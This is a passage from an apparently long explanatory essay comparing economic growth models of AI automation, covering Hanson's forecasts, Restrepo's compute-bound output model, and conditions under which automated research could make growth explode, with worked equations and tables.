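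The book predicts that the economy will double every few weeks, whereas the basic calibration gives a doubling time of 18 months. The shorter figure is based instead on how long factories take to make their own mass in products and on the history of growth rates.

### Growth eras and the forecast for 2025

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In Hanson's view, the best description has three eras, and within each, output tends towards a constant doubling time.

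| Era | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | 144-fold |

If a fourth era brought a similar speed-up, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. The 2008 article gives a range of a week to a month, but its present doubling time of 15 years and past speed-ups of 60- to 250-fold imply three weeks to three months. A range of a week to a month fits the earlier paper's doubling time of 6.3 years.

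A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 12% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. Hanson explained the gap by saying that the industrial era was still arriving and growth would keep rising towards that rate. But AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century fell far behind the long-run accelerating trend, and Jones notes that growth in the United States has stayed near 2%. The industrial era in the table is therefore partly a prediction, which has so far failed. The only completed speed-up is the one from hunting to farming, and its size depends on very uncertain estimates of prehistoric population.

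Hanson concluded that the method dates transitions less reliably than it estimates growth rates. If the industrial era multiplies output about as much as some earlier era did, the next transition would fall in 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066, 2072 or 2162, depending on the era and the curve. Three of those years had already passed. When Hanson fitted the preferred curve only to data up to 1900, it put the full arrival of industry at 2060 instead of 2020. The wording of the forecast also softened, from the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century in the May 2000 revision to "could see" in the version quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

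The 2001 paper nevertheless used this history to defend its 45%. It cited a median projection, with large uncertainty, that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. It added that hardware trends coincidentally pointed to cheap computers as powerful as a human brain at about the same date.

The hardware arrived roughly when predicted, but the predicted growth did not follow. In 1994 Hanson assumed that running a brain would take 10^15 instructions per second. Epoch AI's reference chip, which costs $30,000, performs about that many arithmetic operations per second, though it has far less fast memory than Hanson thought necessary. An economy that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year. By contrast, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median respondent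 in every group expected US growth of 2.5% by 2030.

This failure counts against the extrapolation from past eras much more than against the model, which contains no date. In the model, growth takes off only when computers can do most jobs for less than people earn, which requires the right software as well as cheap hardware. Hanson misjudged where that software would come from. *The Age of Em* assumes that ordinary AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, and in a talk about the book, Hanson estimated that ordinary AI would need another two to four centuries. Trained AI models have since taken on a wide range of skilled work, while nobody has emulated a human brain. The growth formula is the same wherever the workers come from, as long as they can replace people and run on hardware that keeps getting cheaper.

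### The price of computers

The result depends mostly on the second of those conditions. Changing only the rate at which computer prices fall in Hanson's model gives very different economies.

| Computer prices halve every | Growth before | Growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3% | 45% | 18 months |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 25% | 2.8 years |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 12% | 5.6 years |
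| Never | 2.9% | 4.3% | 16 years |

Hanson's rate has held up well. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time of computing per dollar for AI chips at about two years. But the model applies the rate to an economy unlike the one in which engineers observed it, since the exponent on computers rises from 0.02 before the transition to 0.27 afterwards. Computer prices might fall more slowly once the industry supplies most of the world's workers, because it could no longer draw engineers, electricity and factory equipment from the rest of the economy without making them much more expensive. Greater experience and a larger research effort could also make prices fall faster, as in the learning-by-doing variation. Hanson left out both effects by fixing f from outside the model.

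Besides a computer, a robot needs a body, and in the last version of the model every job also needs software, which costs as much as ordinary capital and doesn't get cheaper as hardware does. If hardware and software have equal weight in a machine's work, growth after the transition is 26% instead of 45%. This version may be too pessimistic for today's AI, because it requires more software for every additional machine, whereas any number of machines can run copies of the same trained model. The lower figure is a better guide for bodies, buildings and power lines, which can't be copied this way.

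In a review for Econlib (2016), Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan asserted that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. One commenter replied that an em needs only hardware, electricity, real estate and a network connection, and that all of these could plausibly double monthly. Neither offered numbers. Caplan's objection resembles one Hanson made in June 1998. Machine workers remove the shortage of labour, but not the limits imposed by land and regulatory approval, which Hanson also listed.

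Even without such obstacles, the boom would last only as long as computer prices kept falling. Ten years of 45% growth would make the economy 90 times as large. If computer prices then stopped falling, growth would return to its original 4.3% a year.

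## The view that output grows only as fast as compute

In Hanson's model, growth depends on how fast computers get cheaper. A more recent model, from Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), leaves out prices and includes only how much computing an economy can do. Restrepo concludes that once computers can do every kind of work, output in the long run grows at the same rate as compute, even without other technical progress. The paper does not try to explain why compute grows, and much of the criticism of the model is about that omission.

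### Work done by people or by compute

Restrepo describes production as a long list of kinds of work. For each kind i, the amount done is

X_i = L_i + Q_i/c_i

where L_i is the human labour assigned to it, Q_i is the compute assigned to it, and c_i is the compute needed to match one unit of human labour. The cost c_i differs from one kind of work to another. Output depends on all the X_i together, with constant returns to scale. Within one kind of work, computers can replace people completely, but more of one kind may be a poor replacement for another.

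The model has two premises. The first is that AI progress brings every c_i down to a finite level, where it stays. Restrepo calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning the knowledge of how to turn compute into any useful work. AGI in this sense does not require computers to be cheap. For physical work, Restrepo treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy and assumes that computers can control the necessary machines. For a therapist's work, c_i might be very high, because making up for the missing human touch would take a great deal of compute.

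The second premise is that compute grows without limit. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing power rose from 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s between 1980 and 2007 and has since reached about 10^21, while the eventual ceiling might be near 10^54.

### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Work is a bottleneck if output can grow forever only if the amount of that work also grows forever or an extra unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Restrepo suggests that producing energy, delivering goods and maintaining infrastructure may be bottlenecks. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit both stay bounded. Restrepo's suggested examples are crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

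The word "bottleneck" has caused some confusion. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the model, the economists Benzell and Fradkin report that people at the conference where Restrepo presented it wanted a different term. Most of them took a bottleneck to mean a small step that AI cannot yet do, such as supplying a bank account number. Benzell suggests that bottleneck work is work whose elasticity of substitution with other work is one or less. Restrepo's definition is broader. At an elasticity of 2, if one kind of work stays fixed while output rises 10,000-fold, an extra unit of that work becomes 100 times as valuable, so it counts as a bottleneck even though it never stops output from growing.

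### Why computers take over every bottleneck

Suppose an economy produces only houses, and each house needs one unit of design work and one unit of construction work. Ten people supply one unit of work each and can do either job. Compute can also do either job, and replacing one unit of human work takes 1 unit of compute in design and 9 in construction.

| Compute | Houses | People designing | People building | Compute on design | Compute on construction |
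|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 110 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| 910 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 810 |
| 9,910 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 8,910 |

At first computers only design, which frees people to build, and output is (10 + Q)/2. When Q reaches 10, everyone is building. Each additional house then takes 1 unit of compute to design and 9 to build, so output is (Q + 90)/10.

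If computers only designed houses and left construction to people, as comparative advantage seems to imply they should, output would stop at 10 houses. With 910 units of compute, 900 would have nothing useful to do. Restrepo, in *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for a conference talk on the model, asks what use a world with plenty of bread and no wine would be. Ricardo's original example of comparative advantage, with two countries and two goods, shows only that at least one country specialises. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods. In the house economy, all ten people specialise in construction, but computers can build too.

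The general argument is that computers eventually take over any bottleneck task that only people do. A fixed number of people cannot keep expanding the task, so its value rises. The output that society gives up by assigning compute to the task does not rise, because an extra unit of compute never becomes more valuable as compute becomes more plentiful. The task's value therefore eventually exceeds the output given up, and the task is automated.

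Supplementary work can be an exception. Suppose an eleventh person in the house economy can only sing, the others value the singing at 3 houses, and matching it would take 50 units of compute. Once computers are building houses, those 50 units could produce 5 houses instead, so nobody automates the singing. It adds the equivalent of 3 houses to output and does not slow growth.

### Why output becomes linear in compute

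In the house economy, each builder saves 9 units of compute, so the ten builders are equivalent to 90 units. Once computers do both jobs, the economy in effect has a single input, Q + 90, and with constant returns, output is proportional to it. In general,

Y = A(Q + H)

where A is the output from one unit of compute, here 0.1, and H is the compute equivalent of the human workforce. (Any supplementary work that people keep adds a further, bounded amount.) H also ties wages to the compute that people save. As Q grows, H matters less and less. Doubling compute from 5 to 10 raises output by a third, doubling it from 910 raises output by 91%, and doubling it from 9,910 raises output by 99%.

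The result does not depend on the fixed recipe for a house. If design and construction are instead combined in a Cobb-Douglas function with equal exponents, output grows half as fast as compute while Q is between 10 and 90, because computers design and people build. Above 90, computers do both and output is (Q + 90)/6. Its growth rate then rises towards that of compute.

The equation describes a limit, and output can depart from it along the way. Suppose nobody knows how to automate construction until compute has reached 910. In the version with the fixed recipe, output stays at 10 houses while compute grows 91-fold, then jumps to 100 when someone finds the method. Restrepo expects such jumps wherever algorithms are scarcer than compute, and a smoother path where compute is scarcer.

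### Research without runaway growth

Restrepo then lets some of the compute do research, which raises A. Ideas get harder to find as A rises:

growth rate of A = research effort / A^β

Research effort eventually grows at the same rate as compute, g_Q. For A to grow steadily, A^β must keep pace with it, so A grows at g_Q/β. Output is A times compute, which gives

growth rate of output = g_Q(1 + 1/β)

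If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 3, output grows by 40% a year. Any constant division of compute between research and production gives the same growth rate, though the division affects the level of output. With the δ of 0.02 and η of 2 used earlier for household saving, Restrepo's formula for the best division gives a long-run research share of about 12% of compute. The share is higher at first if science lags behind what the available compute could support.

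Research makes growth faster, but growth doesn't accelerate forever. Restrepo sets g_Q from outside the model, so higher output does not lead to more compute. Better technology also does not make compute more effective at research, since every c_i eventually stops falling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that if better technology did keep making compute more effective at research, a finite-time singularity would be possible even with a fixed amount of compute.

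### Reinvesting output in compute

The first restriction is hard to defend, because companies buy compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and estimates that it is growing fourfold each year. After five more years at that rate, Anthropic would spend about $41 trillion a year, more than the United States now produces. At some point, spending on compute can grow no faster than output. After that, compute growth depends on how much output society reinvests and on what compute costs.

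Let p be the price of a unit of compute, measured in output. If saving pays for compute, the earlier formula for the long-run growth of machines, sA − d, becomes

g_Q = sA/p − d

In the house economy, A is 0.1. If a unit of compute costs a fifth of a house, it earns back half its price every year, like the machines in the first example of saving-driven growth. With 40% saving and 10% wear, growth again settles at 10%. Benzell and Fradkin likewise argue that because Restrepo's limit is an AK model, anyone interested in growth under automation should look at the saving rate. This is compatible with the view that compute sets the pace of growth, since Restrepo's equation links output to compute and saving can explain how compute grows.

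| What determines the growth of compute | Growth of output without research | Growth of output with research |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rate, g_Q | g_Q | g_Q(1 + 1/β) |
| Reinvested output, at a constant price | sA/p − d | rises without limit, and output becomes infinite at a definite date |

The last entry combines two processes that each give only steady growth alone. Research raises A, so each unit of compute can produce more new compute, which does more research. Trammell and Korinek find that when machines can do all production work, this loop leads to a singularity however quickly ideas get harder to find. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a parallel case, in which accumulating data or capital alone gives finite growth but accumulating both gives a singularity. Restrepo's finding that research causes no explosion therefore follows from holding the growth of compute fixed, so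 it is weak evidence against an explosion.

### Will compute keep growing?

In *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) urge economists to model the production of compute instead of assuming it. Epoch AI's GATE model does this by including investment in compute, hardware research, and extra costs for expanding capacity quickly.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can keep growing as it has. Annual gains in the speed of ordinary microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and gains in performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of the slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have, while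 more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45. But algorithms have limits too, and Thompson and colleagues warn that without progress in hardware or algorithms, more compute would cost proportionally more.

One reply, suggested by the reinvestment formula, is that a proportional increase in cost does not stop growth if output rises in proportion too. At a constant price of a fifth of a house, compute still grows by 10% a year. If the price were half a house, saving would not cover wear, and the house economy would stall at 360 units of compute and 45 houses, even though computers could do every job. Thompson and colleagues describe such an outcome, in which automation is feasible but too expensive and compute stops growing. So growth does not strictly require continued progress in chips, but compute must become cheap enough, relative to what it produces, to fund its own replacement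 and expansion.

Growth in compute has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The speed of growth also determines when Restrepo's limit would begin to apply. If matching a person takes as much compute as a human brain, which Restrepo puts at 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s, the world's eight billion people are equivalent to between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27 FLOP/s. Starting from about 10^22 FLOP/s in 2025, AI compute would reach that range in 9 to 14 years if it grew 2.6-fold a year, but in 45 to 68 years if it grew by 22% a year.

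Some work may need far more compute than a brain uses. Thompson and colleagues gave ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar rules, as an example of poor returns to compute. In August 2025 the best AI score on it was 16%, compared with 62% for the average person. Later models have scored far above 16%, which weakens the example. Thompson and colleagues also cited an estimate that people will remain cheaper than computer vision systems at many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halves every year. The best reply is that a general model, unlike a system built for one task, can spread its development cost over many jobs. But this reply does not help where running the model is the main expense.

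### Tastes and scarce materials

Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute could ever replace an athlete, since people watch sport to see human effort. They answer that AI doesn't have to do everything, only enough tasks to keep output growing. Restrepo adds in his slides that human sport and art are unlikely bottlenecks because they compete with AI-made entertainment. Benzell gives the example of a Jewish ceremony in which the parents of a firstborn son pay five silver coins to a priest. Even if only a human priest can perform it, the economy can grow without more such ceremonies or a higher price for them.

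A second objection is to the assumption of constant returns. Restrepo's production function covers tastes as well as technology, and as people get richer they spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment. If those services can be automated at a finite cost, this shift can slow growth but does not stop it. If each house in the example came to need two units of construction, it would take 19 units of compute instead of 10. A continuing shift towards work that needs more compute would make output grow more slowly than compute. If people eventually wanted no more of anything, extra compute would have no value to them.

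Production may also need materials that no amount of work can replace, such as rare earths. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and that an economy with enough energy could keep extracting rare earths because they occur in low concentrations throughout the earth's crust. A shortage is therefore unlikely to stop growth soon, but it could still limit growth later.

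### Does physical work need too much compute?

Bara (2025) argues in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* that the model underestimates physical work. Moravec's paradox is that logic is comparatively easy for computers, while things people do without thinking, such as walking or handling objects, are hard. Bara presents this as correcting an assumption that all work takes the same amount of compute to automate, but Restrepo already lets the amount vary. In the house economy, for example, construction takes nine times as much compute as design.

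Bara's argument is stronger if some essential physical work takes an infinite amount of compute, but that contradicts Restrepo's first premise. Under the Cobb-Douglas version of the house economy, output would grow only half as fast as compute for as long as people did all the building, and workers would keep half of all income. With 910 units of compute, output would be 95 instead of 167. However, a human brain controls a pair of hands with a finite amount of computation, so it is hard to see why a computer would need an infinite amount, and any obstacle would have to be in the robot's body.

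Bara concedes that if the cost is merely very high, automation is delayed but still happens. In Bara's numerical example, compute grows by 22% a year and physical work is automated after 92 years. That figure depends on an error in units. Bara enters the world's compute as 10^22 operations per year, but the underlying estimate is 10^22 per second. Correcting this shortens the wait to about 6 years. The example also has only half a million workers. With three billion workers, the corrected wait would be about 49 years, or 10 if compute grew 2.6-fold a year.

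Bara assumes that an hour of physical work takes 10^21 operations, or nearly 3 × 10^17 per second. Today's robots use much less. Chiam, Fong and Shan (2026), in *Where Does a Robot Think*, report that the company Physical Intelligence runs its π0.7 robot model on a single H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations per second. In their own test, one newer B300 chip controlled seven robots. Robots with human dexterity may need larger models, but a lack of compute does not seem to be holding robots back now. Epoch AI finds that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically use about 1% as much training compute as leading models in other fields.

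Bara may therefore be right that physical work will be among the last to be automated, but for a different reason. Chiam and colleagues expect most of the capital in robotics to go into robots and factories, and less into compute. This matters for Restrepo's result because Q has to include whatever computers need to act on the world. If every unit of automated construction also requires a robot, and the number of robots grows by 10% a year while the number of chips grows by 30%, housing output will eventually grow by only 10% a year.

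## The view that growth runs away when AI workers also do research

In Restrepo's model, the economy grows at a steady long-run rate because nobody can turn extra output into extra compute. Suppose instead that companies can, and that some of the AI workers they add do research. More output then pays for more AI workers, who find more ideas. Those ideas raise the output of every worker and machine, which pays for still more AI workers.

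This loop is stronger than accumulating workers and machines alone because any number of people and machines can use the same idea at once. By the doubled-earth argument, twice as many workers and machines produce twice as much even with the old ideas. If some of the added workers find new ideas, output more than doubles. Human researchers have always had this effect, but in rich countries higher output no longer leads to a larger population, so the loop is incomplete.

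### A growth rate that rises with technology

The simplest version of the loop has a single equation. Let A be the level of technology, starting at 1, and let its growth rate depend on A itself:

growth rate of A = g·A^ε

Here g is the growth rate at the start and ε the strength of the feedback. If ε is zero, growth is exponential, and if ε is negative, growth slows down. If ε is positive, the solution is

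A(t) = 1 / (1 − εgt)^(1/ε)

The expression in brackets reaches zero at time 1/(εg), and A becomes infinite. If ε is 0.5, this takes 100 years when g is 2% a year and 10 years when g is 20% a year.

Growth reaches infinity in a finite time because each doubling is quicker than the one before. In the 100-year case, the first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each takes about 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take 100 years in total.

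| Year | Technology | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 50 | 4 | 4% |
| 80 | 25 | 10% |
| 90 | 100 | 20% |
| 99 | 10,000 | 200% |
| 100 | infinite | infinite |

Little seems to happen in the first half-century. Growth doesn't pass 30% a year until year 93, when technology is 225 times better than at the start. The starting rate g therefore matters as much as the feedback. If AI researchers made progress ten times faster from the start, every date in the table would come ten times sooner.

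### How much automation the loop needs

The strength of the feedback depends on how much of the work machines do and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, worked out the condition for a Cobb-Douglas economy, and Trammell and Korinek restate it more simply. Leaving out constants and the fixed human workforce, the two equations are

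Y = A K^α

growth rate of A = K^ξ / A^β

K now includes AI workers, and α is the share of production tasks that machines do. The exponent ξ measures how strongly research responds to capital. If machines do a share m of research tasks, ξ equals λm.

If society invests a steady fraction of its output, capital stays roughly in proportion to output. Putting K in place of Y in the first equation gives K = A^(1/(1−α)), and putting that into the second gives

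growth rate of A = A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

This is the simplest case again, with ε equal to ξ/(1−α) − β. Growth runs away if

ξ/(1 − α) > β

The left side is how much a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises research. The improvement raises output, and eventually capital, by 1/(1−α) percent, and the extra capital raises research by ξ times that percentage. The right side is how much harder the improvement makes the next idea to find. If the two sides are equal, growth is exponential. If the right side is larger, a constant population cannot sustain even exponential growth.

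The shortcut gives the right condition for runaway growth but predicts it too early, because capital lags behind output when growth speeds up. Charles Jones has since noted that one step in the chapter's own proof is wrong. Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro later produced another.

Growth can run away even if machines don't do all the work. Because ξ = λm, the condition depends only on the two shares of automated work and on the returns to research, λ/β. For growth to run away, machines must do more than the share of production tasks shown in the table.

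| Share of research tasks done by machines | Production share needed if λ/β = 1/3 | Production share needed if λ/β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 90% |
| 50% | 83% | 50% |
| 100% | 67% | 0% |

A common estimate of the ratio for the whole economy is about one third. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use 0.32 and assume that AI can do all research. Their condition, λ/β + α > 1, is the same inequality rearranged, so with a ratio of 0.32, capital's exponent α must exceed 0.68. They consider this easy to meet if AI can replace workers generally, because constant returns would then make the exponent one.

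They also argue that the underlying theory fits the historical record, in which economic growth stopped accelerating once population growth slowed and has rarely stayed far above the fastest rates of population growth. Still, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, partly because the argument depends on using growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

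Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth, much as Davidson does, as output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a year. An economy can grow that fast without any research. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model with fixed technology, growth exceeds 30% if a digital worker costs less than about $15,000 and society saves 20% of output. A rapid wave of automation could also produce a temporary surge of that size. A forecast of 30% growth is therefore a weaker claim than a forecast of runaway growth, and evidence against the research loop does not refute the weaker claim.

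Automating research alone raises growth much less. If machines do all research, but production still needs people and machines and people are gross complements in production, output is roughly proportional to A times the human workforce. Trammell and Korinek find that growth then runs away only if λ exceeds β. If λ/β is one third, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology only from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it.

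The same economy could still have a burst of rapid progress first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The capacity of those chips had been doubling every ten months. If the burst produced machines that could also do production work, α would rise and the economy could then cross the threshold.

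### If machines can do all production work

As α approaches one, the left side of the condition grows without limit, so the inequality holds however quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by zero is a poor foundation for such a strong result, but the original equations confirm it. With Y = AK, they become

growth rate of K = sA − d

growth rate of A = K^λ / A^β

Suppose that A = c/(t* − t), where t* is the date of the infinity and c a constant. The growth rate of A is then 1/(t* − t). Close to t*, wear hardly matters, so capital grows at about sc/(t* − t), which makes K behave like 1/(t* − t) raised to the power sc. The research equation balances if λsc − β = 1, or

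c = (1 + β)/(λs)

Such a constant exists for every positive λ because ideas get harder to find as a power of A, whereas capital grows exponentially even when A does not grow, and an exponential eventually overtakes any power. This agrees with Trammell and Korinek's finding.

The example of saving-driven growth, with A at 0.5, saving at 40% and wear at 10%, settled at 10% a year. Add research with λ at 1 and β at 3, which at first improves the machines by 1.7% a year:

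| Year | Yearly output of one machine | Growth rate of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 34% |
| 30 | 3.5 | 164% |
| 32 | 10.6 | 517% |
| 33 | infinite | infinite |

Any positive λ guarantees that the infinity arrives in finite time, but it could still be far off. If β were 10 instead of 3, research would start more slowly and the infinity would come after about 80 years. If λ were 0.1 instead of 1, it would take about 330 years. Measured returns to research therefore still matter in a fully automated economy, because they determine whether the infinity comes within decades or centuries.

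Land also keeps α a little below one. If natural resources earn 5% of income, α can reach only 0.95, and with λ/β at one third, machines must do more than 15% of research for growth to run away. Trammell and Korinek regard this as a minor obstacle as long as the resource share stays that low.

### Software that improves itself

So far someone has had to build more machines before AI could do more research. There is a shorter loop, in which better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord sets out the usual model, where AI research labour equals compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If A now stands for that efficiency,

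growth rate of A = (QA)^λ / A^β = Q^λ · A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, ε is λ − β, so efficiency runs away if the returns to software research exceed one.

That threshold matters less over a few years than in the long run. Suppose λ is 0.6 and efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it every year. If β is 0.5, efficiency becomes infinite after 14.4 years, and after half that time, 7.2 years, it has risen 1,024-fold. If β is 0.6, growth is exponential and the gain over the same 7.2 years is 148-fold. If β is 0.7, the growth rate keeps falling, but the gain is still 58-fold. A software boom could therefore transform the industry even if efficiency would never become infinite in finite time.

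Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research, the returns to research after that, and the distance to the limits of efficiency. They give a 60% chance that such an explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, in a single year.

In this model AI researchers become cheaper to run but no more intelligent, so Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion. AI could also work on increasing its own intelligence, so the model is something of a lower bound. However, better software might not raise output much. Aghion and colleagues separate cognitive tasks from physical ones and let an AI improve itself at the cognitive ones without limit. If production requires physical work, the direct effect on output may be modest. In Restrepo's house economy, ten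 people would still build ten houses even if design were free and unlimited. Output runs away only if the AI also greatly speeds up innovation in physical work.

### Several kinds of research at once

Ideas in fields other than software can also increase the supply of AI researchers. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. Higher output also finances more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedbacks together overcome diminishing returns.

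A simplified version shows how the loops combine. Suppose that the number of AI researchers depends on software efficiency, chip performance per dollar and spending on chips, and that this spending rises in proportion to output. Let r be the returns to research in each field and m the share of its research that AI does, with 1 for software, 2 for chips and 3 for all other technology. Growth runs away if

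m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + m₃r₃/(1 − α) > 1

Each term gives the further percentage increase in the number of AI researchers that one field eventually produces after an initial 1% rise. The last term contains 1 − α because its effect comes through output. If the terms add up to more than one, each round of the loop produces a larger increase than the one before.

In this version, automating a little of the research in other fields can make up for weak returns in software. Trammell and Korinek derive returns of about 5 for semiconductors, assuming that the industry's progress used no ideas from outside it. If returns are 5 for chips and one third for other technology, α is one third, and AI does 5% of the research in each of those two fields, the last two terms add up to 0.275. Software returns then need to exceed 0.725 instead of 1. Most of the reduction comes from chips, so it would be smaller if much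 of the past progress in chips came from ideas in other industries.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With AI doing all software research and 5% automation in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research and does not predict when that will happen, so it does not forecast a singularity six years from now. The result also depends on recent trends remaining a good guide once machines do the research. Bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, so the speed of automation outside software is a central point of dispute.

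Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The ranking is plausible, since a factory can make more chips of an existing design without new ideas. The loops with lower odds are also faster, and software could start soonest, because changing a program takes less time than building a factory.

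### Data in place of research

Growth can run away even if nobody does research. In *Data-Driven Automation*, machines learn each task from records of people or machines doing it, so production creates data as a by-product, and the data never wear out. A machine's productivity at a task rises with the amount of data raised to a power η between zero and one. If η is 0.5, quadrupling the data doubles productivity.

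With a fixed stock of machines, this loop is slow, and people keep doing a long tail of tasks. If society invests in machines, more machines produce more output, more output yields more data, and more data makes each machine more productive. In a version where all tasks are alike, the economy comes to resemble Y = AK, with A rising as a power of output. The growth rate of capital, sA − d, therefore rises with output. Output becomes infinite in finite time, and by then machines do every task.

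The date at which output becomes infinite depends heavily on η. If a machine initially produces output worth half its own cost each year, society saves 40% of output, and machines don't wear out, that date is about 10 years away when η is 0.5 and 50 years away when η is 0.1.

This route does not need labour and capital to be gross substitutes, as is often required for growth driven by machines. They can remain gross complements for any given division of tasks between them, because the division keeps shifting towards machines. The model's weak point is its assumption that productivity rises with data forever. It treats productivity as the inverse of an AI system's error rate, so productivity approaches infinity as the error rate approaches zero. But a delivery robot that already makes no mistakes cannot deliver more parcels by studying more deliveries.

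### Delays and crowded research

All these equations assume that an improvement takes effect immediately. In reality, a company has to design, test and build the next system before that system can contribute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of this cycle the generation time. It shows that a model with a fixed generation time never reaches infinity, however large each improvement is, because only a finite number of finite improvements can happen in any finite period.

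Delays between improvements rule out infinite output but postpone the explosion by only a few years. In the finite-time economy from the opening comparison of growth paths, output became infinite after 20 years. If improvements there arrive only once a year, output has risen 9.6-fold by year 20, about 2,100-fold by year 25 and more than 200,000-fold by year 26.

Such a model reaches infinity only if each trip around the loop takes less time than the last and the times add up to a finite total. Ord illustrates this with an example from Ray Solomonoff's 1985 work, in which an AI designs faster chips for itself. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

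Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero, since a successor to today's chip-printing technology may take decades to develop and a better way of training models takes months. On this view, growth is more likely to speed up from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, stay there for a while and then level off. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit both that path and one that leads to infinity.

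Crowding may slow research too. The standard equations assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a million of them or a trillion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because researchers can work in parallel only if they can divide a problem into useful parts and combine the results. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

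If crowding sets a fixed maximum on the growth rate of technology, research alone can't cause an explosion. But in an economy where machines do all production work, even steady technical progress keeps raising the growth rate, as in the earlier example of machines that improve by 3% a year. Epoch AI still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, though the usual evidence for one is weaker if crowding matters.

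Another objection is that companies might stop paying for research before growth ran away. An inventor profits from a better product only until someone else improves on it, so if AI made inventions arrive ever faster, those profits would last for ever less time. Trammell and Korinek point out that this is why many growth models have no explosion even though capital does all the research in them. The objection is strongest for companies that make their money by selling inventions. It is weaker for an AI company that uses its own improvements to do further research, and for government-funded research.

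### What infinite output means

A real economy could follow any of these curves only until it hit some limit. The model must therefore stop applying by the date when the curve reaches infinity.

Aghion and colleagues observe that some writers use "the singularity" to mean the moment when a quantity becomes infinite, while others, apparently including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who dates it to 2045, mean the moment when growth begins to accelerate. The two moments are a century apart in the 100-year example, so a date for the singularity is hard to interpret without knowing which one the writer means.

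The significance of an infinite result also depends on which quantity becomes infinite. Ord gives the example of the average time a machine works before it makes a mistake. If that time becomes infinite, the machine is perfectly reliable, which breaks no law of physics. Similarly, infinite efficiency at one kind of task would leave an AI's other abilities finite. But an economy's physical output can't become infinite, because producing it takes matter and energy.

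How fast output can grow depends on how far the economy can expand before it reaches a limit. In the simplest model, the growth rate at the limit is g × X^ε, where X is the size of the economy relative to its starting level. If g is 2% and ε is 0.5, a limit at 25 times the starting level would stop the acceleration in year 80, when growth had reached 10% a year, which is too slow to count as explosive. A limit at 10,000 times the starting level would let growth reach 200% a year.

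## The view that growth will stay far slower

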